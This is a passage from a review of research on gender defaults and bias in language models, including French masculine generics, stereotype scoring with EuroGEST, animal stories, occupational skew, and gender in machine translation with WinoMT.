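Doyen and Todirascu use a Pareto comparison instead of a single ranking, which would require deciding how many neutral nouns are worth one inclusive form. A model does better with a lower ratio of masculine generics and higher ratios of inclusive and neutral forms. One model beats another if it does at least as well on all three ratios and better on at least one. The models that no other model beats make up the Pareto frontier.

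The method is not very informative when models differ by small amounts in different directions. Doyen and Todirascu also report the share of responses containing each kind of form, which allows the same comparison. For the prompts without masculine generics, all six models are on the frontier. Ministral has the lowest share of responses with masculine generics, Llama the highest with inclusive forms, and GPT-4o mini the highest with neutral nouns. Each of the other three has a combination of shares that no rival beats. For the prompts with masculine generics, Gemini, Llama and GPT-4o mini remain on the frontier, and Gemini beats the other three.

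Inclusive forms were too rare to affect these results much, appearing in less than 1 per cent of each model's responses to the first group of prompts. Llama used them most often in both groups, in 0.92 and 2.09 per cent of responses, and the differences among the other models were mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

### Are the models worse than people?

On average, 27.57 per cent of responses contained at least one masculine generic when the prompt had none, compared with 78.55 per cent when the prompt had them. The lower figure is calculated over all responses to those prompts, including ones that mention no people. Among responses that did mention people, between 69 and 76 per cent contained a masculine generic, depending on the model.

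For comparison, Doyen and Todirascu analysed two sets of answers written by people. One came from the Oracle, a page where French Wikipedia users answer each other's questions. The other, oasst2, came from volunteers for the Open Assistant project, who wrote both sides of conversations with an imaginary chatbot. The table gives the results for prompts without masculine generics. Its last column, the rate for all responses, is the product of the other two columns, the share of responses that mention people and the rate among those responses.

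| Writer | Masculine generic, all responses | Masculine generic, responses that mention people | Responses that mention people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Oracle) | 30.9% | 72.8% | 42% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.0% | 73.6% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 27.7% | 72.4% | 38% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.6% | 75.6% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.8% | 72.1% | 37% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 26.7% | 69.1% | 39% |
| Ministral 8B | 26.6% | 75.8% | 35% |
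| People (oasst2) | 22.9% | 73.9% | 31% |

Per response, the oasst2 volunteers used masculine generics less than any model, by a margin larger than chance would explain. But they also mentioned people least, and when they did, they used masculine generics about as often as the models. As a share of nouns referring to people, masculine generics were most common in the oasst2 answers, at about 65 per cent. Whether chatbots appear more or less masculine than people therefore depends on whether responses or nouns are counted.

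The ratio per noun is the better guide to a writer's habits, because an answer doesn't score worse just for being about people. The rate per response is closer to what a user encounters, but it depends heavily on the answer's topic and length, since a long answer has more chances to include a masculine noun. The Oracle volunteers had the highest rate per response, so even on that measure people are not consistently better than the models.

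Two versions of the paper show how much the choice of denominator matters. In the 2025 version, Doyen and Todirascu reported masculine generics in 39.5 per cent of all responses, compared with 27.57 per cent in the later version, which covered the same six models. The average among responses that mentioned people was 73.1 per cent in both, which suggests that the denominator for the overall figure changed.

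The rate rose from 27.57 to 78.55 per cent partly because prompts with masculine generics more often led to responses that mentioned people. By the same arithmetic as in the table, about 83 per cent of the responses to these prompts did so, compared with about 38 per cent for the other prompts. That difference alone would have raised the rate to around 61 per cent. The rest of the increase came from the wording of the responses. Among those that mentioned people, the share with a masculine generic rose from 73 to 95 per cent. Some of this must be repetition, as when a model asked about a *sauveteur* (lifeguard) uses the same word in its answer.

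Answers from two sets of volunteers are weak evidence of how people write, and those volunteers answered different questions from the ones most of the models got. Better baselines are hard to find. Müller-Spitzer, Ochs and colleagues (2025) note in their study of the German press, *Geschlechtsübergreifende Maskulina im Sprachgebrauch*, that there are still few corpus studies of how writers use masculine generics.

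All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. Some papers published in 2026 also used older models. *L’écriture inclusive dans les invites des modèles de langue* (Ducel, Sato and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models selected in March 2025. *Tackling the Generic Masculine* (Schmidt and Hess, 2026) tested Mistral 7B in German and found that an instruction to write neutrally raised its neutrality score from 12 to 42 per cent.

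Sémagramme's *Bias Leaderboard for Neutral Prompts* ranks models by how far their French cover letters lean towards one gender when the prompt does not indicate the applicant's. In its entries from May 2025, Mistral 7B leaned masculine by less than one point and Gemma 2 2B by almost 24, while the base version of CroissantLLM leaned feminine by about 8. A cover letter is about one applicant, so these are not masculine generics in the strict sense. But with so much variation among small models of similar age, the French percentages may not hold for the models of late 2026.

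### Separating the default from stereotypes

Counting words in finished answers doesn't show how strongly a model preferred the masculine, as the earlier example of greedy decoding showed. EuroGEST, a set of test sentences in 30 European languages, uses the model's probabilities instead. Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025) built it mainly to measure stereotypes, but they first had to estimate the masculine default so they could remove it.

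The sentences come from an earlier collection of 3,565 first-person English statements, each linked to one of 16 stereotypes, such as "women are neat" or "men are leaders". "I am emotional" doesn't reveal the speaker's gender in English, but in Slovak a man would say *Som emotívny* and a woman *Som emotívna*. To get both versions, Rowe and colleagues ran each statement through Google Translate twice, once as something "the man said" and once as something "the woman said". They kept the two translations as a pair if the only difference was one or two letters in a single word. If the translations were identical, as they always are in languages like Finnish, the researchers added a phrase such as "he said" or "she said" to make a pair.

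For each version S of a sentence, they computed the average log probability per token,

ℓ(S) = (1/T) × Σ log P(token t | tokens before it),

where T is the number of tokens. They then turned the difference between the two versions into a score between 0 and 1:

r = 1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ(masculine) − ℓ(feminine))).

A score r of 0.5 means no preference, and a higher score means a preference for the masculine. For example, if the tokens of the masculine version have a geometric mean probability of 0.30 and those of the feminine version 0.20, r is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.20), or 0.60.

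A stereotype's masculine rate is the average of r over its sentences. Rowe and colleagues note that models prefer masculine forms by default, and to different degrees in different languages, so these rates can't be compared directly across languages. They estimate the default for each model and language by averaging the masculine rates of seven feminine and seven masculine stereotypes, assuming that the two sets roughly cancel out. They then measure how far each stereotype's rate departs from that average.

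In their example, the default is 0.60 and sentences about being neat score 0.45. Taken alone, 0.45 is close to even and suggests a very slight association with women. Subtracting it from the default gives 0.15, a much clearer shift towards the feminine. A masculine stereotype that scored 0.60 in this model would not count as a stereotype, because its score would be the same as the default.

The subtraction is accurate only if the two sets of stereotypes are equally strong. If the masculine stereotypes are stronger, the average is too high and the estimate counts part of the stereotype's effect as the default, so Rowe and colleagues call it a proxy.

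The scores also understate the model's preferences, because they average over the whole sentence and most tokens are the same in both versions. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, only the last one shows gender, and the masculine ending is four times as probable as the feminine. The score is then only 0.53. A score of 0.60 for a sentence of that length would mean that the masculine version as a whole was about 58 times as probable as the feminine one, not that the model chose the masculine 60 per cent of the time.

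Rowe and colleagues tested 24 models and found 13 of the 16 stereotypes consistently across languages. The strongest were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong, tough and professional. Larger models had stronger stereotypes. Instruction tuning did not reliably weaken them and sometimes made them stronger, whereas it reduced the skew in OLMo. Rowe and colleagues use the masculine default only as a correction when measuring stereotypes, and don't rank languages by how masculine their defaults are.

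### What a model makes of an inclusive form

The tests so far concern the forms a model produces. Another question is how a model continues a text that already contains a particular form. If a German text mentions *Tierärzt\*innen* ("veterinarians", with the gender star), does the model go on to write about men, women or people?

Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025), in *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, tested this using coreference, the relation between two expressions for the same person or group. They adapted sentence pairs from a French experiment on human readers. The first sentence names a group, as in "The athletes were waiting on the steps." The second begins "It was obvious that some of the …", and the researchers recorded the model's probabilities for "men", "women" and "people" as the next word.

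The German test used ten occupations, each in eight forms: the masculine, the feminine, both genders in either order, and four spellings that join the two with a capital I, a colon, a star or an underscore. Combining these with 44 sentence frames and three possible continuations gave 10,560 test items. The test covered one German model, Leo Mistral 7B.

*Männer* ("men") was the most probable continuation after every form, even the feminine *Tierärztinnen*, which can only mean female vets. All the inclusive forms raised the probability of *Frauen* ("women") and *Personen* ("persons") compared with the plain masculine, and the star raised *Frauen* more than any other inclusive form did. But no form made *Personen* more probable than *Frauen*, even though the star, colon and underscore are meant to include people who are neither women nor men.

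Statistically, the choice between *Männer*, *Frauen* and *Personen* accounted for 33 per cent of the variation in probability, and the match between that word and the form in the first sentence for only 5 per cent. In English, the match mattered most. Qwen2.5, the largest of six English models at 32 billion parameters, generally continued with "women" after "sportswomen" and with "people" after "athletes". Some masculine preference remained, because after a neutral noun "men" was about three times as probable as "women". In the singular, after a neutral noun such as "the athlete", "they" was only about an eighth as probable as "he". (The paper describes "he" as 88 per cent more probable, but its own figures mean that "they" was 88 per cent less probable, which is a far larger gap.)

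The German result is weaker evidence than it first seems. *Männer* may be a likelier word than *Frauen* or *Personen* at that point in the sentence, whatever came before, and the test did not check this with a version that left out the first sentence. Rowe and colleagues subtract a default for this reason. The German wording is also looser than the English. "Some of the men" must refer to members of a group, but *einige Männer* ("some men") in the German example could be new arrivals standing near the vets. The change between forms is more informative than the level for any one form, and it went in the direction that supporters of inclusive forms hope for.

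A small follow-up supports the same conclusion. Bartl and colleagues let the German model continue 160 texts freely, and one author labelled the continuations. Inclusive forms generally led to neutral continuations, and paired forms led to more paired forms. The model often just repeated the noun from the first sentence, which the main test had prevented by offering it only three words to choose from.

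Ducel and colleagues studied a similar question in French by asking five models to name five famous authors, singers or members of some other profession, as people might really ask a chatbot to do. They combined 49 professions, six grammatical forms and three verbs, and ran each prompt ten times on each model, which produced 44,100 texts. They then used Wikidata to find the gender of the people named. If the masculine plural *auteurs* were generic for a model, the model should name about the same mix of men and women as it does for *auteurs et autrices*.

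| Form in the prompt | Men among the people named, lowest and highest model |
|---|---|
| Masculine (*auteurs*) | 80–90% |
| Masculine first (*auteurs et autrices*) | 65–72% |
| Feminine first (*autrices et auteurs*) | 49–63% |
| Shortened (*auteur·rices*) | 19–79% |
| Feminine (*autrices*) | 11–36% |

The masculine produced more men than either pair in every model, and Ducel and colleagues conclude that the models treat it as referring to men. But the pair may not be a neutral baseline. Someone who writes *autrices et auteurs* probably wants some women in the list, and a model could reproduce that association. Consistent with this, putting the feminine first lowered the share of men by about 12 points on average, even though the order doesn't change whom the phrase covers. A noun like *artistes*, which has one form for both genders, would have made a better baseline, but Ducel and colleagues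 left such nouns out because they wanted to compare endings. The experiment therefore shows that the form of the prompt matters a great deal, but not how much of the gap comes from the masculine suggesting men and how much from the pair being read as a request for women.

Shortened forms such as *auteur·rices* had the least predictable effect. With these forms, 19 per cent of the people Mistral 7B named were men, almost the same as with the plain feminine. For CroissantLLM the figure was 79 per cent, not far below its figure for the masculine. Ducel and colleagues suspect that the tokenizers cause this difference. CroissantLLM's tokenizer splits the word into *auteur*, the dot and *rices*, which leaves the masculine noun intact, while Mistral's breaks up *auteur* as well. They have not tested this explanation, and two models are too few to confirm it.

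### Ambiguous nouns, automatic labels and non-binary forms

The French counts include words that may not be masculine generics. Among the fifteen most frequent "generics" in responses to prompts that contained a masculine generic, *homme* ("man") ranks second and *monsieur* ninth. *Homme* can mean humanity, but it often just means a man, and *monsieur* is a form of address for men. Together they make up about 16 per cent of the occurrences of those fifteen words. In responses to the other prompts, *monsieur* is not in the top fifteen and *homme* accounts for under 5 per cent, so the 27.57 per cent figure is probably less inflated than the 78.55 per cent figure.

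GPT-4o mini, which checked the nouns, also mistakenly labelled as human the mates of a butterfly, some dwarves who forge magic weapons, and the characters in old Disney films. Such errors are too rare to change the overall result, but they would matter more in a collection of stories. The filter for texts about particular people has a larger effect. It kept 7,221 of Claude 3 Haiku's responses to the 10,000 prompts, but only 3,432 of Mistral Small 3's. The comparison therefore uses partly different prompts for each model, which makes the ranking of the models less reliable than the average.

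Automatic counting also credits inclusive forms that don't exist. Llama began a letter to a teacher with *Cher/e Monsieur(e)*, although the feminine of *monsieur* is *madame*. In a vocabulary list, it translated "husband/wife" as *Mari(e)*, but "wife" is *femme*. A program that looks for feminine endings in brackets counts both as successes. Spelling is another problem, because the same inclusive word may be written with a star, a dot, a slash or brackets. A Polish project on training models to write inclusively, *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025), converts starred and slashed forms into full pairs before scoring them.

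In the German test by Schmidt and Hess, a second language model labelled all the output as masculine, feminine, neutral or mixed. Repeating the labelling gave the same result 99 per cent of the time. The labels are therefore stable, but they could still be wrong, because a model can repeat its mistakes. Rowe and colleagues had translators check samples of their sentences, and the translators agreed with 94.5 per cent of the gender labels in the languages that mark gender.

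Non-binary people barely appear in any of these measurements. EuroGEST has only masculine and feminine versions, partly because many of its languages have no settled non-binary endings. Doyen and Todirascu searched for *iel* and similar pronouns and found almost none. One of the few examples is a Claude 3 Haiku response about pronouns themselves. Ducel and colleagues included a form meant to signal non-binary people, *auteur·rice·x·s*, but it made no detectable difference compared with *auteur·rices*. Non-binary people were under 1 per cent of those named, whatever the prompt, and appeared slightly more often for professions that people associate with women.

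## English: unstated gender in pronouns, stories and descriptions

English rarely forces a writer to state gender, because the writer can use *they*, repeat the noun or, for an animal, use *it*. So when a model writes *he* for a character of unspecified gender, grammar explains less of the choice than it would in French or German. A test in English has to record both how often a model leaves gender out and which gender it picks when it states one.

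### Stories about talking animals

Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models finish short stories about talking animals. Earlier research had found that children's authors favour male characters even more strongly among animals than among people. Each prompt gave an opening, such as "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving, …", and asked for up to three sentences to follow it. The openings combined seven animals (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig and rabbit) with four settings (farm, kitchen, river and store). Finkley and colleagues ran each combination 50 times at each of two or three temperatures per model, producing 23,800 stories.

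A coreference program separated the animal's pronouns from those for anything else in the story, such as a farmer or a jar of honey. The animal's pronoun was masculine in 40.6 per cent of stories (9,673) and feminine in 2.2 per cent (513). It was neutral in 38.2 per cent, nearly always *it*. In the remaining 19 per cent the animal had no pronoun, and the model just repeated "the pig" or "the bear".

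| Model | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Masculine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 78% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 97% |

Finkley and colleagues argue that neutral wording makes the bias worse by nearly erasing female characters. The table only partly supports this. Models that used more neutral wording had fewer masculine animals but not consistently fewer feminine ones, which were scarce either way. GPT-5.1 specified a gender in two-thirds of its stories and still produced hardly any females. OLMo 3 specified gender least often, and its ratio of males to females was the least uneven.

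The characters' gender depended heavily on the type of animal. Each animal appeared in 3,400 stories. Birds were gender-neutral 96.3 per cent of the time, while two-thirds of dogs were masculine. Only 8 of the bears, 19 of the dogs and 43 of the rabbits were female, and cats made up just over half of all the female characters. The setting mattered much less. The kitchen, which the researchers had thought might suggest a woman, produced fewer female animals than the river. Sampling temperature had little effect.

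The true number of female animals may be even lower. When Finkley and colleagues checked 200 stories by hand, they found that a fifth of those the program had labelled feminine were not. They then reviewed the stories labelled neutral, but they don't report reviewing the rest of those labelled feminine.

Singular *they* appeared in only two stories. Bartl and colleagues similarly found that *they* was much less probable than *he* after a neutral singular noun. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), which tested whether models keep using the pronouns a person has chosen, also found *they* less often than expected. When models replaced an unfamiliar pronoun such as *ze*, the substitute was usually *he* or *she*, though some models used *they*.

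### How people finish the same story

The prompt came from a survey that Walsh ran with The Pudding, a data-journalism outlet, in which 1,327 people completed nearly the same line. They made the animal masculine in 39.9 per cent of stories and feminine in 13.4 per cent. Finkley and colleagues conclude that models were one-sixth as likely as people to make the animal female.

That comparison is uneven because everyone in the survey wrote about a river, while the models' figure covers all four settings. The table also shows the models' results for the river alone.

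| Writer and setting | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Masculine animals per feminine one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, river | 46.7% | 39.9% | 13.4% | 3 |
| Models, river | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 11 |
| Models, all settings | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 19 |

In the river stories, the models were about five times less likely than people to make the animal female, but they also made it male less often. Whether the models have a stronger masculine default than people depends on the measure, because their masculine forms were rarer as a share of all stories but much more dominant among the animals that had a gender.

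The survey respondents were not a representative sample. The Pudding recruited them on social media and by email, offering a chance to win merchandise, and 56 per cent of those who gave their gender were women. They also read a cover story about a 1980s study of "predictive tendencies", which the models were not given. In a broader sample, the share of female animals might well be lower than 13.4 per cent, but it would have to fall below 3 per cent to match the models.

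Published books lean the same way. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) describes an earlier study of 300 popular children's books by Walsh and The Pudding. Most of the common animals in those books were usually male, and frogs and wolves were male more than 90 per cent of the time. Cats, ducks and birds leaned slightly female. In the models' stories almost every bird was called *it*, whereas a model that copied these books would make some birds female.

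### Did later training cause the avoidance?

Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers trained their models to avoid gender as a safeguard against bias. Walsh told UW News that this was a hypothesis, and that researchers can only test such models from the outside because most are proprietary.

Some of their results fit this idea. The models were more neutral than people for six of the seven animals, and the gap for cats was one of the largest (88.6 per cent neutral against 52.7). Models also avoid gender when writing about people. *ProText* (2026), a test of how models handle gender when they rewrite texts, includes a message from someone whose partner, Parker, wants to go skydiving. GPT's version calls the writer "an individual". *ProText* presents this as one of several good examples but doesn't say how common such rewrites are.

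Other results are harder to explain as a safeguard against guessing gender. Such a safeguard should apply to dogs as much as to birds, but the river stories used neutral wording for 98.7 per cent of birds and only 35.9 per cent of dogs. People also used neutral wording most for birds, probably because *it* is the ordinary English pronoun for a bird. GPT-5.1 is newer than GPT-4o but avoided gender much less. Finkley and colleagues said they chose animals partly because they expected that developers had not trained models for such stories, whereas developers almost certainly had for stories about doctors or flight attendants. A general habit of avoiding gender could still have spread to animals, but the study can't distinguish that from ordinary usage.

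A direct test was possible for one of the six models, OLMo 3. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the version produced by each stage of its training, so anyone can give the same prompt to the early and late versions, but Finkley and colleagues tested only the finished model.

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) made this comparison, but for people. They had four versions of OLMo 3 7B write 9,600 short narratives about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender. The first version had only pretraining. The second added instruction tuning, the third added training on pairs of better and worse answers, and the fourth added reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. A classifier then labelled each worker as male, female or neither.

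The odds of a female label rose with each stage of training. They were 2.31 times as high as the pretrained model's after instruction tuning, 2.77 times after the next stage and 3.14 times at the end. If the pretrained model made half the workers in a job women, the final increase would bring their share to 76 per cent. The first increase is the least certain, because the pretrained model can't follow instructions and got a differently worded prompt. The three later versions all got the same prompt.

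So later training can change a model's choice of gender considerably, as Finkley and colleagues suppose. In OLMo 3, however, it made human characters female more often, and the finished model still made only 3.2 per cent of its animals female. The pretrained model already overrepresented women, compared with US employment figures, in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues first considered. The instruction-tuning data don't explain the later increase, because feminine words outnumbered masculine ones by only 7.7 per cent and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men.

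The wording of a prompt can also create a default. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked models to make thousands of arbitrary choices, first directly and then in 30 everyday situations. One version of OLMo 3 answered 42 in 73 per cent of trials when told to choose a random number, but in only 13 per cent when the request involved something like a raffle ticket. But when asked to choose a butterfly, it picked the monarch almost every time, whatever the wording. Across four models, only about a quarter of the strong preferences remained after rewording.

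Finkley and colleagues changed only the animal and the place in an otherwise fixed sentence, so their percentages could shift with a different opening. Vo and colleagues found that wording mattered in OLMo 3, though their questions did not concern gender. The share of questions with one dominant answer rose from 17.8 per cent after pretraining to 51.5 per cent at the end of training, but nearly all the new preferences disappeared when they reworded the question. The scarcity of female animals in Finkley and colleagues' results is probably more robust than the exact rate of neutral wording, since it held in all six models.

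### Which words set women apart

A text can also mark a woman's gender by how it describes her. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) introduced a way to find differences in how models describe different groups without listing stereotypes in advance. The researchers prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe imaginary people, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The prompts covered five racial or ethnic groups and three genders, and the models produced 2,700 descriptions.

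Their method, Marked Words, compares how often each word appears in descriptions of a marked group and an unmarked one. Suppose that a word occurs *a* times in *A* words about women and *b* times in *B* words about men. It also occurs *p* times in *P* words of background text, for which Cheng and colleagues used the rest of their collection. The difference in log-odds is

δ = log[(a + p) / (A + P − a − p)] − log[(b + p) / (B + P − b − p)].

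Dividing by the approximate standard error gives a score that allows for chance:

z = δ / √(1/(a + p) + 1/(b + p)).

A word counts as distinctive if z is above 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The background counts keep rare words from looking important. Suppose each of the three texts has 10,000 words, and "delicate" occurs 30 times for women, 5 times for men and 10 times in the background. Then δ is about 0.98 and z is about 3.2, so the word counts as distinctive. A word that occurs twice for women, never for men and once in the background has a slightly larger δ, but its z is only about 0.95. For a group such as Asian women, a word must be distinctive in comparison with both descriptions of white people and descriptions of men, tested separately.

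In 2023, Cheng and colleagues found that the words that distinguished models' descriptions of women included "delicate", "petite", "beauty" and "grace". Those for non-binary people were mostly about gender itself, such as "identity", "norms" and "pronouns". When the models wrote stories, the only distinctive words for the unmarked groups, apart from explicit labels, were "town" and "shop". Stories about marked groups, especially women of colour, had words like "determined" and "dreams". Almost all of these words are complimentary, so a test for insults would have missed them.

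The method can't show which group a model treats as the default, because the researchers have to choose the default beforehand. Cheng and colleagues chose men and white people based on earlier research, including Bailey and colleagues' study of "person" and "man". Their prompts also named the men's gender, and the descriptions of men had distinctive words too, such as "beard", "jawline" and "muscular". The lists therefore show that the models described women and men differently. Showing that the models treated men as the default would require comparing both sets of descriptions with descriptions of a person whose gender the prompt didn't state.

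In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe people in 63 occupations, using prompts that didn't mention gender. They sorted the descriptions by the gender the model had chosen and applied an adjusted version of Marked Words, adding ordinary English to the background text so that common words like "the" would not count as distinctive. Words about empathy, caring and appearance were still distinctive of women. Unexpectedly, words about family were distinctive of men more often than of women. The descriptions also resembled those the models wrote when told the person's gender, on average more closely in GPT-4o mini than in the older GPT-3.5.

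Newer work still finds such differences, though they can be small. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) compared 62,711 children's stories that models had written for a son or a daughter. The ratio of words about agency (acting and achieving) to words about communion (caring and belonging) was 16.3 per cent higher in stories for sons. All 15 models with enough usable stories had a higher ratio for sons. But more than 98 per cent of the stories had both kinds of word, so stories for daughters also had heroes who act, and the balance between the two kinds of word differed only slightly.

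### Women in most of the jobs

The same experiment by Mickel and colleagues is also evidence against a general masculine default. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 all described more women than men, and GPT-4o mini often made women the majority even in jobs that men dominate. Manual jobs were the exception, with little change for plumbers, carpenters, janitors and technicians. Mickel and colleagues left out descriptions with no clear gender, so their figures don't show how often the models avoided specifying one.

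In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found the same lean towards women in stories. They asked ten models for the opening of a story about a person in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per model, and inferred the main character's gender from the name. Women were at least 80 per cent of the characters in 35 occupations, while men reached that level in only 5.

Yet the order of the occupations, from most male to most female, was conventional. In all ten models it matched people's ratings of how masculine each job seems better than it matched the US workforce, although those ratings date from 2003. Chen and colleagues had thus found a stereotype that determined which jobs had more women than others, combined with a *feminine* default that raised the share of women in nearly all of them.

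Chen and colleagues attribute the surplus of women to instruction tuning and training on human feedback. They point out that GPT-2 XL, which had neither, made 82 per cent of its characters men. But GPT-2 XL is also much older and smaller than GPT-4o and was trained on different text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of later training. Gadhia and colleagues make a better comparison because they follow a single model, and their results suggest that later training adds to a skew that pretraining can already produce.

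The apparent size of the surplus of women depends partly on how researchers count it. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) tested 25 occupational groups and found that models over-represented women in more groups than they over-represented men. But even a slight imbalance in a batch of 24 stories counted as over-representation, and the overall gap was only about 2 per cent.

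van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, had four models generate over 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations, with a field for gender in each. The models mostly gave every worker in an occupation the same gender. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium did so in every profile, and GPT-4 in 99 per cent.

In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the model reversed the real gender majority. In 20 of these, it made most workers women in an occupation where most are men. All four models made most chefs women, although women are 23 per cent of American chefs. Gemini 2.5 made 85 per cent of software developers women, compared with 20 per cent in the workforce. But the models exaggerated the male majority among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians.

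The study's results conflict on whether the models lean towards men or women overall. Women were modestly over-represented on average across occupations, but a regression that pooled the four models put them 6.1 points below their real share in a typical occupation. Separate regressions put them 7 to 11 points above it in three of the models and 7.6 points below it in Gemini, which had the most reversals. The uniformity within each occupation is much clearer than any overall lean.

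### Girls who play football

Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, tested stereotypes without naming an occupation. They wrote 20 pairs of sentences in the style of schoolchildren, with spelling mistakes, and asked GPT models to imagine the writer's name, age and gender. One sentence in each pair had a feminine cue, such as a doll or ballet, and the other had a masculine one, such as a Superman figure or football. Three pairs stated the gender outright as a check. They gave each model every sentence ten times.

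For each sentence, they calculated an "inclusivity index", the average distance between the stereotypical answer and the model's answer, with a girl as 1, a boy as 0 and a non-binary writer as 0.5. The index is therefore the share attributed to girls for masculine sentences, with non-binary writers counted as half, and one minus that share for feminine sentences. The table converts both to the share attributed to girls.

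| Model | Feminine sentences | Masculine sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 25% |

GPT-3.5 attributed a sentence about playing football with a cousin called Michael to a girl in every trial. It also chose a girl in nine of ten trials for a child who had drawn themselves as a boy, and in five of those nine it mentioned diversity when asked why. Rowe and colleagues estimate a model's default by averaging over masculine and feminine stereotypes. Under the same calculation, GPT-3.5 attributed 74 per cent of the sentences here to girls and GPT-4o 61 per cent. By that measure, these models also had a feminine default, though it was weaker in GPT-4o.

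The estimate assumes that the masculine and feminine cues are equally strong, and they probably aren't. Plenty of girls play football and like blue, but few boys buy skirts or have a father who calls them his little princess. A careful guesser would therefore also attribute more of the masculine sentences to girls than feminine ones to boys. The asymmetry resembles the one between *lion* and *lioness*, because the masculine activities are open to everyone and the feminine ones mark the child as a girl. But an activity open to everyone would leave the writer's gender uncertain, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose a girl ten times out of ten for "My favorit color is blue!"

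Fulgu and Capraro also found a reversed bias in moral judgements. GPT-4 always strongly disagreed with harassing a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, but its answers about harassing a man averaged 3.34 on a scale from 1 to 7. They attribute both results to later training that put more emphasis on the inclusion and protection of women. The moral questions state each person's gender, so they don't measure which gender a model assumes when none is given.

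Some models favour men in one setting and women in another. In Finkley and colleagues' study, GPT-4o made 93 per cent of its gendered animals masculine, but in the stories Chen and colleagues collected, its human characters were mostly women. OLMo 3 7B also favours masculine animals and female workers. Developers may have corrected their models for stories about occupations, which researchers have studied for years, and overlooked animals. That would explain much of the contrast, but not why OLMo 3 already favoured women in most occupations before any instruction tuning.

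## Translation: when the target language requires a gender

In 2014 the historian of science Londa Schiebinger pointed out that automatic translators often defaulted to masculine pronouns. In *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2018), Prates, Avelar and Lamb measured how often Google Translate did this. They put 1,019 job titles into sentences like the Turkish *o bir mühendis* ("he or she is an engineer"), in 12 languages where such sentences don't mark gender, and had Google Translate turn them into English.

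The English translations had a male pronoun in 58.9 per cent of cases, a female one in 11.8 per cent and a neutral one in 15.9 per cent. The researchers could not identify a pronoun in the rest. Each job title counted once, however many people do the job, so these averages are hard to compare with the workforce. The results within each field are more informative. Male pronouns were 17 times as common as female ones in science and engineering, and about twice as common in healthcare, even though women hold at least three-quarters of US healthcare jobs.

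The share of female pronouns also differed between languages. It was 2.7 per cent in translations from Turkish but 34.3 per cent in those from Hungarian. The study's Hungarian sentence about a nurse may help to explain the difference. It used *ápolónő*, which ends in *-nő* ("woman"), so "she" was the correct translation.

Later in 2018, Google began to let users choose between a feminine and a masculine translation in some cases. Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 100 studies in *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* and concluded that no simple technical fix exists, although many researchers had expected a quick solution in 2018.

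### A choice that English leaves open

The early tests translated into English, where the software could have written "they". Italian seldom has a neutral option, so "the doctor" normally becomes either *il dottore* or *la dottoressa*. A few nouns avoid the problem, such as *l'assistente* ("the assistant"), which has the same form for both genders because the article loses its vowel.

Which gender is acceptable depends on the rest of the text. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) gives the example "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation." The word "her" shows that the doctor is a woman, so the correct Spanish is *la doctora*, and a system that ignores this cue and writes *el doctor* has mistranslated the sentence. Nothing in the sentence indicates the nurse's gender, so *la enfermera* and *el enfermero* are both acceptable,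 and a system's preference for one shows up only over many such sentences.

The Spanish translation that Stanovsky and colleagues print has *el doctor* and *la enfermera*. It gets the doctor wrong and gives the nurse the stereotypical gender. Someone then has to correct the doctor, at a cost in time and money that Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) set out to measure in *What the Harm?*

### The WinoMT test

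Stanovsky and colleagues built WinoMT, which became one of the most widely used tests of gender in translation. It has 3,888 English sentences about people in various occupations. A pronoun shows that the person in question is a man in 1,826 sentences and a woman in 1,822, while the gender stays open in the other 240. In "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books," for example, readers understand that "she" is the librarian because people consult those who are knowledgeable. Half of the gendered sentences fit the stereotype for the job, as judged by US employment figures, and half go against it.

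The scoring is automatic. One program matches the English word "librarian" to its counterpart in the translation, and another works out that word's grammatical gender. The test then reports three numbers:

accuracy = sentences with the correct gender / all sentences

ΔG = F1(men) − F1(women)

ΔS = F1(stereotypical) − F1(anti-stereotypical)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For women, precision is the share of feminine translations that refer to women, and recall is the share of women the system translated with feminine forms. A positive ΔG means the system does better on men, and a positive ΔS means it does better when the person fits the stereotype.

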